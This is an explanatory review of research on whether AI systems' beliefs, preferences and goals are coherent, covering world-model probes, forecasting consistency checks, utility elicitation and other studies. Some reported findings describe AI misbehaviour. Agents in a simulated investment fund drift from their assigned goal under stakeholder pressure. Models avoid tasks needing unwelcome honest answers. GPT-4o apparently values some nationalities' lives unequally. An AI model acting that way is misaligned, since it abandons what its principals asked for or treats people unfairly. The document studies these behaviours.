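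An observer needs a *normative assumption* to recover an answer. This is their term for a premise, which observation cannot supply, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. A common one is noisy rationality, on which an agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes slips. This rules out the mirror image, since an agent must on the whole value what it usually does. However, it handles systematic faults badly. If the purchasing agent always orders the backup when the form mentions "a 30% chance of shortage", an observer who assumes noisy rationality will mistake this bias for a goal and conclude that the agent likes backups.

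Researchers can rerun an AI system from exactly the same starting point, which they cannot do with a person. But Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the complete policy, so no number of reruns would remove the need for a normative assumption. Examining the system's internal workings is different, because they are not part of its policy.

### Noise that looks like a cycle

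Even an observer who accepts that an agent can be rational but noisy can mistake noise for conflicting preferences. If an agent decides between X and Y, Y and Z, and X and Z by flipping a coin each time, there are eight equally likely patterns of choice. Two of them are cycles, so the agent will seem to have cyclic preferences one time in four.

A stable ranking does not prevent this. In a random-utility model, the agent chooses the option with the highest utility after a random disturbance has been added to each. If the disturbances are independent and follow normal distributions, the probability of choosing x over y is

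P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ is the size of its disturbance, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both σ equal 1, the formula gives Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76. If X, Y and Z have averages of 2, 1 and 0, the agent chooses X over Z about 92% of the time. If each comparison has new disturbances, the agent's three choices form a cycle in about one round in ten, although its ranking of the options by average utility never changes.

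Repeating each comparison and taking the majority choice can produce a cycle even when every single choice follows a consistent ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the example of an academic adviser who meets a student at one of three places, A, B or C. The student offers her two of them, and she picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in a different classroom on each of three days, so she ranks the places ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her preferences are not cyclic on any single day.

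They propose a different test, the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Any agent that always acts on some consistent ranking must satisfy this condition for every three options, even if the ranking changes from day to day. The adviser does, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague can violate it even though his majority choices consistently rank A above B and B above C. If he chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1.

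When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to many sets of data on people and animals, including some from studies designed to provoke intransitive choices, violations were no more common than chance would produce. But passing the test does not prove that preferences are consistent. An agent that switched equally often between a cycle and its exact reverse would pass, because it would choose each option half the time in every pair. The dispute about people has continued. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of a classic lottery experiment and found that a model allowing intransitive preferences fitted most individuals' choices very well.

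Anyone who finds a cycle in a language model's choices should therefore check whether the prompts for the three comparisons differed in a way that could have changed the model's ranking. If an irrelevant detail changed it, the model's preferences still conflict, but the conflict is that they reverse with the wording, and the cycle is a result of those reversals.

### Repeating and rewording the prompt

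Repeating an identical prompt is not a clean test for action instability, because a reasoning model writes different reasoning each time and may reach its answer with a different belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason several times about the same uncertain case, such as whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was the werewolf. They then drew several separate probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates. A simple repeat test would have attributed all of this variation to instability.

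Whether such a model has incoherent beliefs depends on whether we count a single run or all its runs together as the system. If one run ends with a probability of 0.3 and another with 0.6 for the same claim, they cannot both be correct, but each run may act consistently on its own figure. Consistency within the run is enough for a single agent in the middle of a plan, while a company with thousands of copies at work also needs the runs to agree with each other.

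Steady answers are weak evidence of coherence, because a developer can make a model's answers nearly identical just by turning off the random sampling of words.

Changing only the wording of a choice tests for preference incoherence, because a coherent agent should still rank the options the same way. But it is hard to make sure that nothing else has changed. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability of an event was above one third, told it that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that gained 2 points if the event occurred and lost 1 if it did not. An agent that maximises expected points should act above a probability of one third in all three versions.

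One study used 16 prompts about each case and inferred a single number from a model's answers, which it treated as the model's belief. This number predicted the strongest models' answers well. Weaker models were also more likely to act when the number was higher, but how high it had to be depended on the prompt's wording, and it often had to be higher for bets. This looks like one belief shared across the prompts, combined with a decision rule that shifts with the wording. In the strongest models, that shift had largely disappeared.

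This interpretation assumes that a model holds the same belief under all 16 prompts. If the word "bet" made a model less confident, its answers would look the same as if it required a higher probability before acting. Smolin and Wilder also point out that reluctance to bet may be risk aversion, in which case the three versions are not equivalent for the agent and there may be no incoherence.

### Supplying a fact

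Suppose an agent orders the wrong load after a bridge closes, then corrects the order when told about the closure. Ignorance would explain the correction, but so would fragmentation. The agent may already have had the closure in its records and used it in another part of its work, but not applied it to this order until reminded. The experimenter therefore needs to find out what the agent believes before telling it about the closure.

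Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, compared what OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reported with what it did in a small grid world, where it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it, so telling it about the wall would have given it no new information. The researchers present these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are. They also asked about the wall in a separate run from the one in which the model moved, so the model may not have had the same belief in both.

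The team also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning, made it choose a move, and asked it six questions about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times. An answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases, which suggests that factual mistakes caused few of the changes in move. Smolin and Wilder found a much larger role for belief, partly because a Werewolf player has to guess, whereas this model's prompt showed the whole grid and left little to be uncertain about. The count would also miss any cases where the model became more or less confident in a belief without becoming wrong.

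### Restating the goal

If an agent still has its original goal but has stopped acting on it, a reminder just before the decision should help. A proposal posted on LessWrong in 2026 uses this idea to divide the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured into three failure modes. An agent may lose track of important information it read much earlier, such as its goal or a safety warning. It may fail to look for information that a single query would have found. Or it may take everything into account and still choose badly, because its training left a gap or a conflict in its values.

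To tell these apart, the author suggests putting the earlier information back just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent a way to ask for more information before it acts. Any failures that persist under both changes would count as failures of values. The author predicts that lost information will explain most of the failures, especially when the model reasons for a long time. The proposal includes no results, so this prediction is untested.

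The distinction is useful to developers because each failure would need a different remedy, but it does not match the three kinds of incoherence. Losing track of a goal is a form of action instability if the goal has not changed. Failing to look something up may be ignorance, and can even be sensible if looking takes a lot of effort. A gap in values may produce a bad but coherent preference. The proposal has no category for conflicting beliefs, so they would be classed as failures of values, along with random slips and lack of skill. Much of the original data also consists of exam questions, which contain no earlier warning to restore.

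The reinsertion test can also make a reminder look effective when it isn't. The purchasing agent orders wrongly one time in ten, so if a researcher reinserted the goal and reran its failures, about 90% of them would disappear by chance even if the reminder did nothing. The test therefore needs a comparison group of failures rerun without the reminder.

A test that reminds an agent of its goal also needs a comparison with other sentences, because late additions to a prompt can have strong effects regardless of their content. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning claiming that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the sentence switched its choice every time. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence switched the choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence did so in only 9.6%. These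 sentences recommended moves rather than restating goals, but they show why a reminder's success is hard to interpret: the agent may have recovered a goal it already had, or it may just be following the latest text. Testing a sentence that urges a rival goal would help to distinguish the two, since an agent with an intact goal should resist it more.

### Looking inside the model

Internal representations offer evidence that behaviour cannot. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact, such as the agent's position, from the numerical activity inside the model. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate what the model believed about the grid, and they inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. They then defined the belief-action gap:

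Gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

Both expected values use the beliefs that the probes found, so a gap of zero means that the model chose the best move given those beliefs, even if they were wrong. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the team made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. On positions outside their training data, the probes identified the model's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards, so reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without improving those beliefs.

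The estimate of the agent's values is the weak part of this measurement. The team inferred those values by assuming noisy rationality, so the identification problem also affects the experiment. The resulting model predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the agent's values.

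A probe can also find information that does not guide the choice. Okcu and colleagues used the model's activity just before it answered to predict, fairly well, how decided it was. But when they altered this activity to push the model towards a particular move, they succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random alteration of equal size. Replacing all the activity in that stretch of reasoning with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best. The team stresses that other alterations might work better. Until one does, a probe that finds the right goal in a model as it fails shows that the goal was present, but not that it influenced what the model did.

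## How consistent are the beliefs and world models of current AI systems?

Language models have given probabilities that cannot all be correct, and have misapplied concepts they could define. But some of the evidence for inconsistent beliefs is weaker than it looks. Several prominent results come from small models trained on a single subject, such as taxi routes or planetary orbits. Some of those models lack a belief the researchers expected to find, and at least one has the right beliefs but cannot always use them.

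### Fragmented beliefs

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs imply that the angle between the street and the railway was at least 50 degrees, but the third implies that it was at most 20.

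In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, but Lewis obviously did not believe everything. His explanation was that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, and that he used different fragments in different situations. One contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he did not reason from them together. When he finally did, he immediately revised his beliefs and concluded that both ran northeast–southwest. Lewis thought that other bodies of information, such as databases and encyclopedias, could safely contain contradictions in the same way.

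Information can also be fragmented without being contradictory. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man called Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he cannot remember. Elga and Rayo represent what he knows with an access table, in which each row pairs a situation with the information he can use in it, rather than saying simply that he knows this fact or does not. Jack acts rationally on the information in the current row, so what he knows depends on the task.

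If one of these tables had a separate row for every situation, it would only list what the agent does and explain nothing, so Elga and Rayo want rows broad enough to reveal patterns. They deliberately leave open what mechanism produces those patterns, and philosophers disagree about it. Schwarz, in a 2026 blog post, calls the picture of information stored in separate fragments a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* sets out an alternative in which limited access to information comes from how a mind processes its representations rather than from a division into separate belief states.

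With these distinctions, we can separate four reasons why the purchasing agent might send a lorry over a closed bridge:

- Its belief is false, because all its records list the bridge as open.
- The belief is missing, because it has no information about the bridge.
- Its beliefs are inconsistent, because its road map lists the bridge as open and its news file lists it as closed.
- Its beliefs are unconnected. It correctly recorded the closure while answering a customer's email, but does not use that record when it plans a route.

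Only the third is belief incoherence, though inconsistent beliefs may survive because they are also unconnected, as Lewis's were.

### The map inside a taxi model

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They wanted to know whether the models had learned a world model, an internal representation of how their surroundings work, in this case a street map.

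Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, but this is weak evidence that they had learned a map. The team illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because the columns are so rarely full.

The team therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and are headed for the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible from there. A model trained on shortest routes treated such pairs alike only 10% of the time. A larger model trained on random walks through the city did so 50% of the time. The team then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.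 They concluded that the model's representation of Manhattan was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal activity, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there. To check whether the model used this information, they altered its activity to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 200 such tests, the model chose the right move for its new position 93% of the time. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it did so 8% of the time.

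The model made these errors because it lost track of its position on the map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so the pattern for one intersection partly activates the patterns for others. The signal for the true position is usually strong enough to dominate, but it weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were almost absent from the training data. The model may then choose a turn that is legal only at another intersection.

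Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the stricter test. In every pair, the model correctly identified the intersection where both routes ended, and the failures arose later, in the continuations. When the team kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the test score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

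The random-walk model therefore has a consistent map but cannot always connect it to its current location. This differs from the fragmentation Lewis describes, in which conflicting beliefs are never active at the same time. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the correct intersection was still the most active one, but other intersections were also active and promoted turns that were legal only at those intersections.

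In the models trained on shortest routes, or on slightly varied versions of them, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively, with the same accuracy. They also found much weaker evidence that these models represented the streets. Vafa's team had read the current position correctly in over 90% of examples from the same kinds of model, so the models' maps may be incomplete rather than absent. Their failures seem to come mostly from missing beliefs.

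### When does an internal pattern count as a belief?

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model counts as a belief. Roughly, accuracy means that it usually matches the facts, coherence means that its contents fit together logically, uniformity means that it works the same way across subjects, and use means that the model acts on it.

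By these standards, the random-walk taxi model does well on accuracy and use, and there is some evidence of coherence. When Beckmann's team activated the pattern for one intersection and gave the model a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets they tested. But because the model covers only Manhattan, it can't be used to test whether its representations are uniform across subjects.

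Researchers who study general language models often use truth probes, which estimate from a model's activity whether a statement is true. High accuracy alone would not show that a probe had found the model's beliefs. The probe might rate both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" as probably true, or work for geography but not for medicine. It might also pick up information that the model never uses. Okcu and colleagues could not rule this out for gpt-oss-20b.

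### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later trained a 109-million-parameter model on ten million simulated solar systems in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* The model learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions were poor. They searched for the formula that best described these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and found five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law. In one of them, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

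The team concluded that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which would be a clear case of fragmentation. A simpler explanation is that the model used one flawed method throughout. The search always returns some formula, so it may return a different one for each sample if the model's predictions have little to do with mass and distance. The team did check that their search recovers Newton's law from good predictions, but that doesn't show what a strange formula means when the predictions are bad.

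*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure partly to how the model received its data. Each coordinate came as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing indicated that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. The model learned the layout of space only roughly, so it could not reliably work out the distances that gravity depends on.

Liu and colleagues then trained small models on ordinary numerical coordinates. They measured how well they could read different quantities from each model's activity, using a score on which 1 is a perfect fit:

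| Earlier positions the model could use | Shape of the orbit | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The models with a long memory predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did, while those with a short memory used something closer to Newton's force. The long-memory models made better predictions. A model that fits ellipses does not contradict itself. It has no precise belief about force because it can predict orbits well without one, so failing a test for Newton's law is not evidence of incoherence.

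The 2025 orbit study also includes a small test of general-purpose models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining values. They did not tell the models that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably did not lack the knowledge. The test does not show whether they failed to connect the law to an unlabelled list of numbers or recognised it and calculated badly.

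### Probabilities that do not fit together

The most direct evidence of inconsistency in language models comes from forecasting. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, by applying ten checks to the probabilities they gave for logically related events. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, and the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both A and B.

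They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, which turns the Dutch book into a matter of degree. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p and its negation the probability q, the measure is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is 0 when p and q sum to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a V of about 0.01. The team chose this value as the threshold for failing a check because even a good forecaster's answers vary a little from run to run. The purchasing agent's forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 give about 0.095. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give a V of about 0.057, although their sum differs from 1 by 0.1, the same as for 0.5 and 0.6.

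More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. One possible reason is that a forecaster can pass some of the weakly correlated checks without knowing anything. A forecaster that answered 0.5 to every question would pass the negation check but fail the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

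These checks reveal real belief incoherence in what were then leading models. However, the forecaster answered each question separately, without access to its other answers. As with Smolin and Wilder's repeated runs, the inconsistency may arise between runs rather than within one. A model that gave incompatible probabilities in two conversations might detect the conflict if it were given both figures together.

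The taxi study found a similar inconsistency in judgements about logic puzzles. Vafa and colleagues gave language models clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. The team then compared different sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. A consistent reasoner would accept the same further clues after either set, but GPT-4 did so only 21% of the time. The scoring is strict, since one mismatched clue fails a comparison. Still, GPT-4, a leading model at the time, treated equivalent information differently.

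### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they only had to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. (The published rate is 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.)

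The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin's fake villages, and argue that no person would combine the same right and wrong answers. This seems too strong, because plenty of people can define a sonnet but not write one. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme. GPT-4o evidently had no false belief about the scheme. It may have been unable to use its knowledge while writing, much as Jack could not use his when asked about apartment 23-H, or it may have been bad at writing verse.

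Judging an example does not require writing skill, so errors on that task are better evidence that the models' definitions were unconnected to how they used the concepts. But some of the correct answers were matters of judgement, such as experts' decisions about whether posts from an online forum showed a particular psychological bias. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures to incoherence in the models' representations of concepts. A gap between defining and applying a concept does not establish this by itself, since a model could have a single, consistent understanding of the concept and apply it unreliably. All seven models are well over a year old, and their successors may have quite different error rates.

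### Can reasoning join the fragments?

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga represent one mind as a family of probability functions, each tied to a different choice situation. On their theory, a rational agent need not see everything that follows from what it knows, but it should often follow trains of thought that make its beliefs more unified. It can choose what to think about next by expected utility. If a reasoning model's written reasoning works like such a train of thought, we might expect the model's beliefs to be less fragmented.

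The evidence so far is mixed on whether reasoning helps. In the orbit test, the prompt let o3 and the other models reason at any length, but most of their predictions were still poor. In the study of concepts, DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, had the lowest error rate at judging examples but tied for the highest at editing them. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, reasoning made a model's moves more consistent with its beliefs but did not make the beliefs more accurate.

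Paleka and colleagues tried to make a model's forecasts consistent with each other. Their program asked the model several related questions and then adjusted the answers to remove any opportunity for a guaranteed profit from betting on them. The resulting forecasts did better on the consistency checks that the program had optimised for, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. Lewis's example suggests why. There can be several ways to remove a contradiction, and consistency alone doesn't determine which belief to change. Lewis could have just given up the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, which would have left his beliefs consistent but still wrong.

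Written notes and search tools may help more with unconnected beliefs. Elga and Rayo point out that computer hackers in the early 1980s prized phone books sorted by number, although these contained the same entries as ordinary ones. Similarly, a searchable file would let the purchasing agent find the bridge closure under either the customer's name or the road's. But the agent would still have to think to search, and then use what it found. According to Beckmann and colleagues, Lepori and others (2026) found that language models can form a representation of something in their prompt and still fail to use it when it is needed.

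### What inconsistent systems can still do well

A system may need very little consistency to perform well on familiar tasks. The taxi model trained on shortest routes had a patchy map, but it found the true shortest route on 97% of journeys that were not in its training data. It did much worse when forced off its usual routes. Vafa's team replaced some of the model's chosen turns with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model, which had a much better map, still produced valid routes every time with 10% of turns replaced, and 51% of the time with 75% replaced.

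Some mistaken beliefs also make no difference to the next action. The random-walk model represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, so if it briefly confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. Its record of recent positions often lets it recover before the mistake matters. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 in models trained on the board game Othello. When they asked a model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one.

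A forecaster can also be useful on each question separately even if its answers are inconsistent with each other. By 2024, several studies suggested that systems built on language models could rival human forecasters, although such models failed checks as simple as whether the probabilities they gave for an event and its negation added up to one. The inconsistency causes problems when a decision depends on several answers at once, just as Lewis could have followed either the street or the railway without difficulty but might have got lost on a journey that used both.

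## How consistent are the preferences and goals of current AI systems?

Researchers who report that a language model has inconsistent goals may have found any of four things:

- Its rankings form a cycle.
- Its rankings change with the wording of the question, or with the character that the prompt tells it to play.
- It states one preference and acts on another.
- The goal its behaviour serves changes during a task, which is goal drift.

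Cycles and reversals caused by wording alone are preference incoherence. The other cases are less clear. A model that ranks outcomes differently when told to play a pacifist than when told to play a general may simply be following instructions. A model that states one preference but acts on another may have coherent preferences but describe them badly. An agent whose goal changes halfway through a task may have coherent preferences before and after the change.

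### Utilities from pairwise choices

The best-known evidence for coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, with instructions to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the two options to cancel out any tendency to choose the first. For each pair, they then had the proportion of answers that favored one outcome over the other, such as 80% for a kayak over a horse.

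Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that seemed close in utility or that it had rarely compared. The team then fitted a random-utility model, which gave each outcome the average utility and amount of noise that best reproduced the proportions in the AI's choices. If an AI's choices were full of contradictions, no such set of numbers would predict them well.

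The predictions became more accurate as the models grew. More capable models also had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if coin flips decided each preference. Larger models also followed expected-utility theory more closely. The utility they gave to "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" was nearer to the average of their utilities for $100 and $0. In 20 two-stage scenarios, the value they gave the first stage more closely matched the value of the outcomes it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work lowered the chance of a promotion.

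### Fewer cycles or stronger preferences?

Cycles can become less common even if models have not resolved any conflicts among their preferences. In the earlier example of a noisy agent with a stable ranking, the average utilities were 2, 1 and 0, and about one round of choices in ten formed a cycle. With averages of 4, 2 and 0, and the same ranking and noise, fewer than one in a hundred would. The low rate in the largest models is good evidence that they have few real cycles. But smaller models may also have few real cycles, and may only choose less consistently between outcomes they value almost equally.

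Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar trend in 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They offered each model pairs of questions from a set of 200, mostly real questions from Quora, and the model had to answer the one it chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67.

Part of this trend comes from position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its position. Wang's team randomised the order of the questions, so a model that always chose the first one would in effect choose at random and often produce cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60. In a separate experiment with occupational tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after a similar exclusion, which could easily be chance.

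The two teams disagree about whether position bias is incoherence. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking A is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Their evidence is that the fitted utilities predict other choices much better after averaging over both orders, which turns this habit into a 50–50 preference. Wang and colleagues count the resulting cycles as incoherent whatever their cause. Gustafsson's test for indifference, which slightly improves one option, could help settle this. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option in either position. If the model still always chose A, either its position bias would be overriding a preference or it would have a gap in its preferences.

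*Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of newer models, found that coherence did not steadily improve with size. It introduces the "value ladder", which varies one relevant property of a statement in seven steps, from three negative versions through the original to three positive ones. Across 100 ladders, with reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. This test differs from counting cycles, so both studies' results can be right. Because a language model wrote the ladders, some apparent incoherence may come from steps in a questionable order.

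### Does GPT-4o value some lives more than others?

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did not get this figure by asking the model for an exchange rate. They estimated its utility for saving different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, a is how strongly utility rises with that number, and b depends on the country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

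N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a)

Suppose b differs by 0.46 between two countries. One life from the second country is then worth 1.6 lives from the first if a is 1, and ten if a is 0.2. A high exchange rate can therefore come from a small difference between countries when a model's preferences depend only weakly on the number of lives.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the unequal values depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives between every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. They concluded that the model largely constructs such answers in response to the format, and that what look like deep biases may be artifacts of the test.

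Both teams found unequal ratings when GPT-4o had to choose, but they disagree about what the ratings mean. An indifferent agent can break ties the same way every time, so GPT-4o could be indifferent and still consistently favor one group when the numbers of lives are equal. But tie-breaking would not explain a choice to save one Japanese person over nine Americans. If GPT-4o reliably made that choice and also said that the lives were equally valuable, its preferences would conflict. Khan's team averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their experiment does not rule this out. OpenAI may also have trained the model to give the neutral answer.

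### Wording, format and assigned character

The two papers disagree more directly about how stable preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typos, different phrasings and different labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The resulting utilities were highly correlated across these variations.

Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of the text of an answer. All five models' answers changed significantly, often by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. The team had set the models to give nearly deterministic answers, so random word choice cannot explain much of the change, which looks like preference incoherence.

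Both results could still be true of the same model. Mazeika's outcomes include an asteroid strike and being given a kayak, and utilities for such different things will correlate strongly even if the model often reverses its choices between similar outcomes. Mazeika's team also averaged over the order of the options, whereas Khan's team treated the effect of order as part of what they wanted to measure. Most likely, models have stable preferences between very different outcomes and much less stable ones between similar outcomes.

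Preferences can also depend on the role that the prompt assigns. Khan's team asked models to compare cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The letters had been rewritten to express six cultural traits, such as individualism, and the role significantly changed how the models judged three of these traits. Khan and colleagues consider the roles irrelevant to the quality of a letter, though a coach and an employer might reasonably look for different things. Mazeika's team found larger effects from a larger change of character, when they had a model answer as different American politicians. The model's utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

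The politicians experiment isn't a sign of incoherence, since the model did what the prompt asked. It is harder to tell whether the model has preferences of its own that stay the same across ordinary uses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model ranks countries differently depending on the context in which developers deploy it. This counts against describing a national bias as a fixed property of the model, though the model could still have coherent preferences within each context.

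### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its choices in concrete scenarios. For example, a model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, and then decide whether to divert a trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley is hypothetical too, so the test compares two kinds of statement. A mismatch is more like a preference ranking that changes with the wording than a gap between what a model says and what it does.

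The size of the gap also depends on whether the model may decline to choose. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removes weak preferences and makes the stated ranking agree much better with forced choices in scenarios. But when neutral answers are allowed in the scenarios, many models consistently answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated preferences and scenario choices falls to around zero or below. With so few definite choices left, a low correlation is weak evidence that the model's values conflict.

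Wang and colleagues came closer to testing how models act, because their models had to carry out the task they chose. All 20 models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Most also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. These preferences may be inconvenient for users, but a model that always avoids awkward questions is being consistent. Having to do the task gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if it cares which task it does, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

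### Goal drift

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents keep a goal during a long task. They had a model manage a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving discouraging news, as well as emails from dissatisfied stakeholders who argued for the other goal but never ordered the model to adopt it.

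Their main score compares the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal with and without this pressure:

Goal drift = (share without pressure) − (share under pressure)

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The team counted negative scores as zero, so random variation alone can produce a small positive average.

Many of the scores were too large for that explanation. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits had scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. But drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

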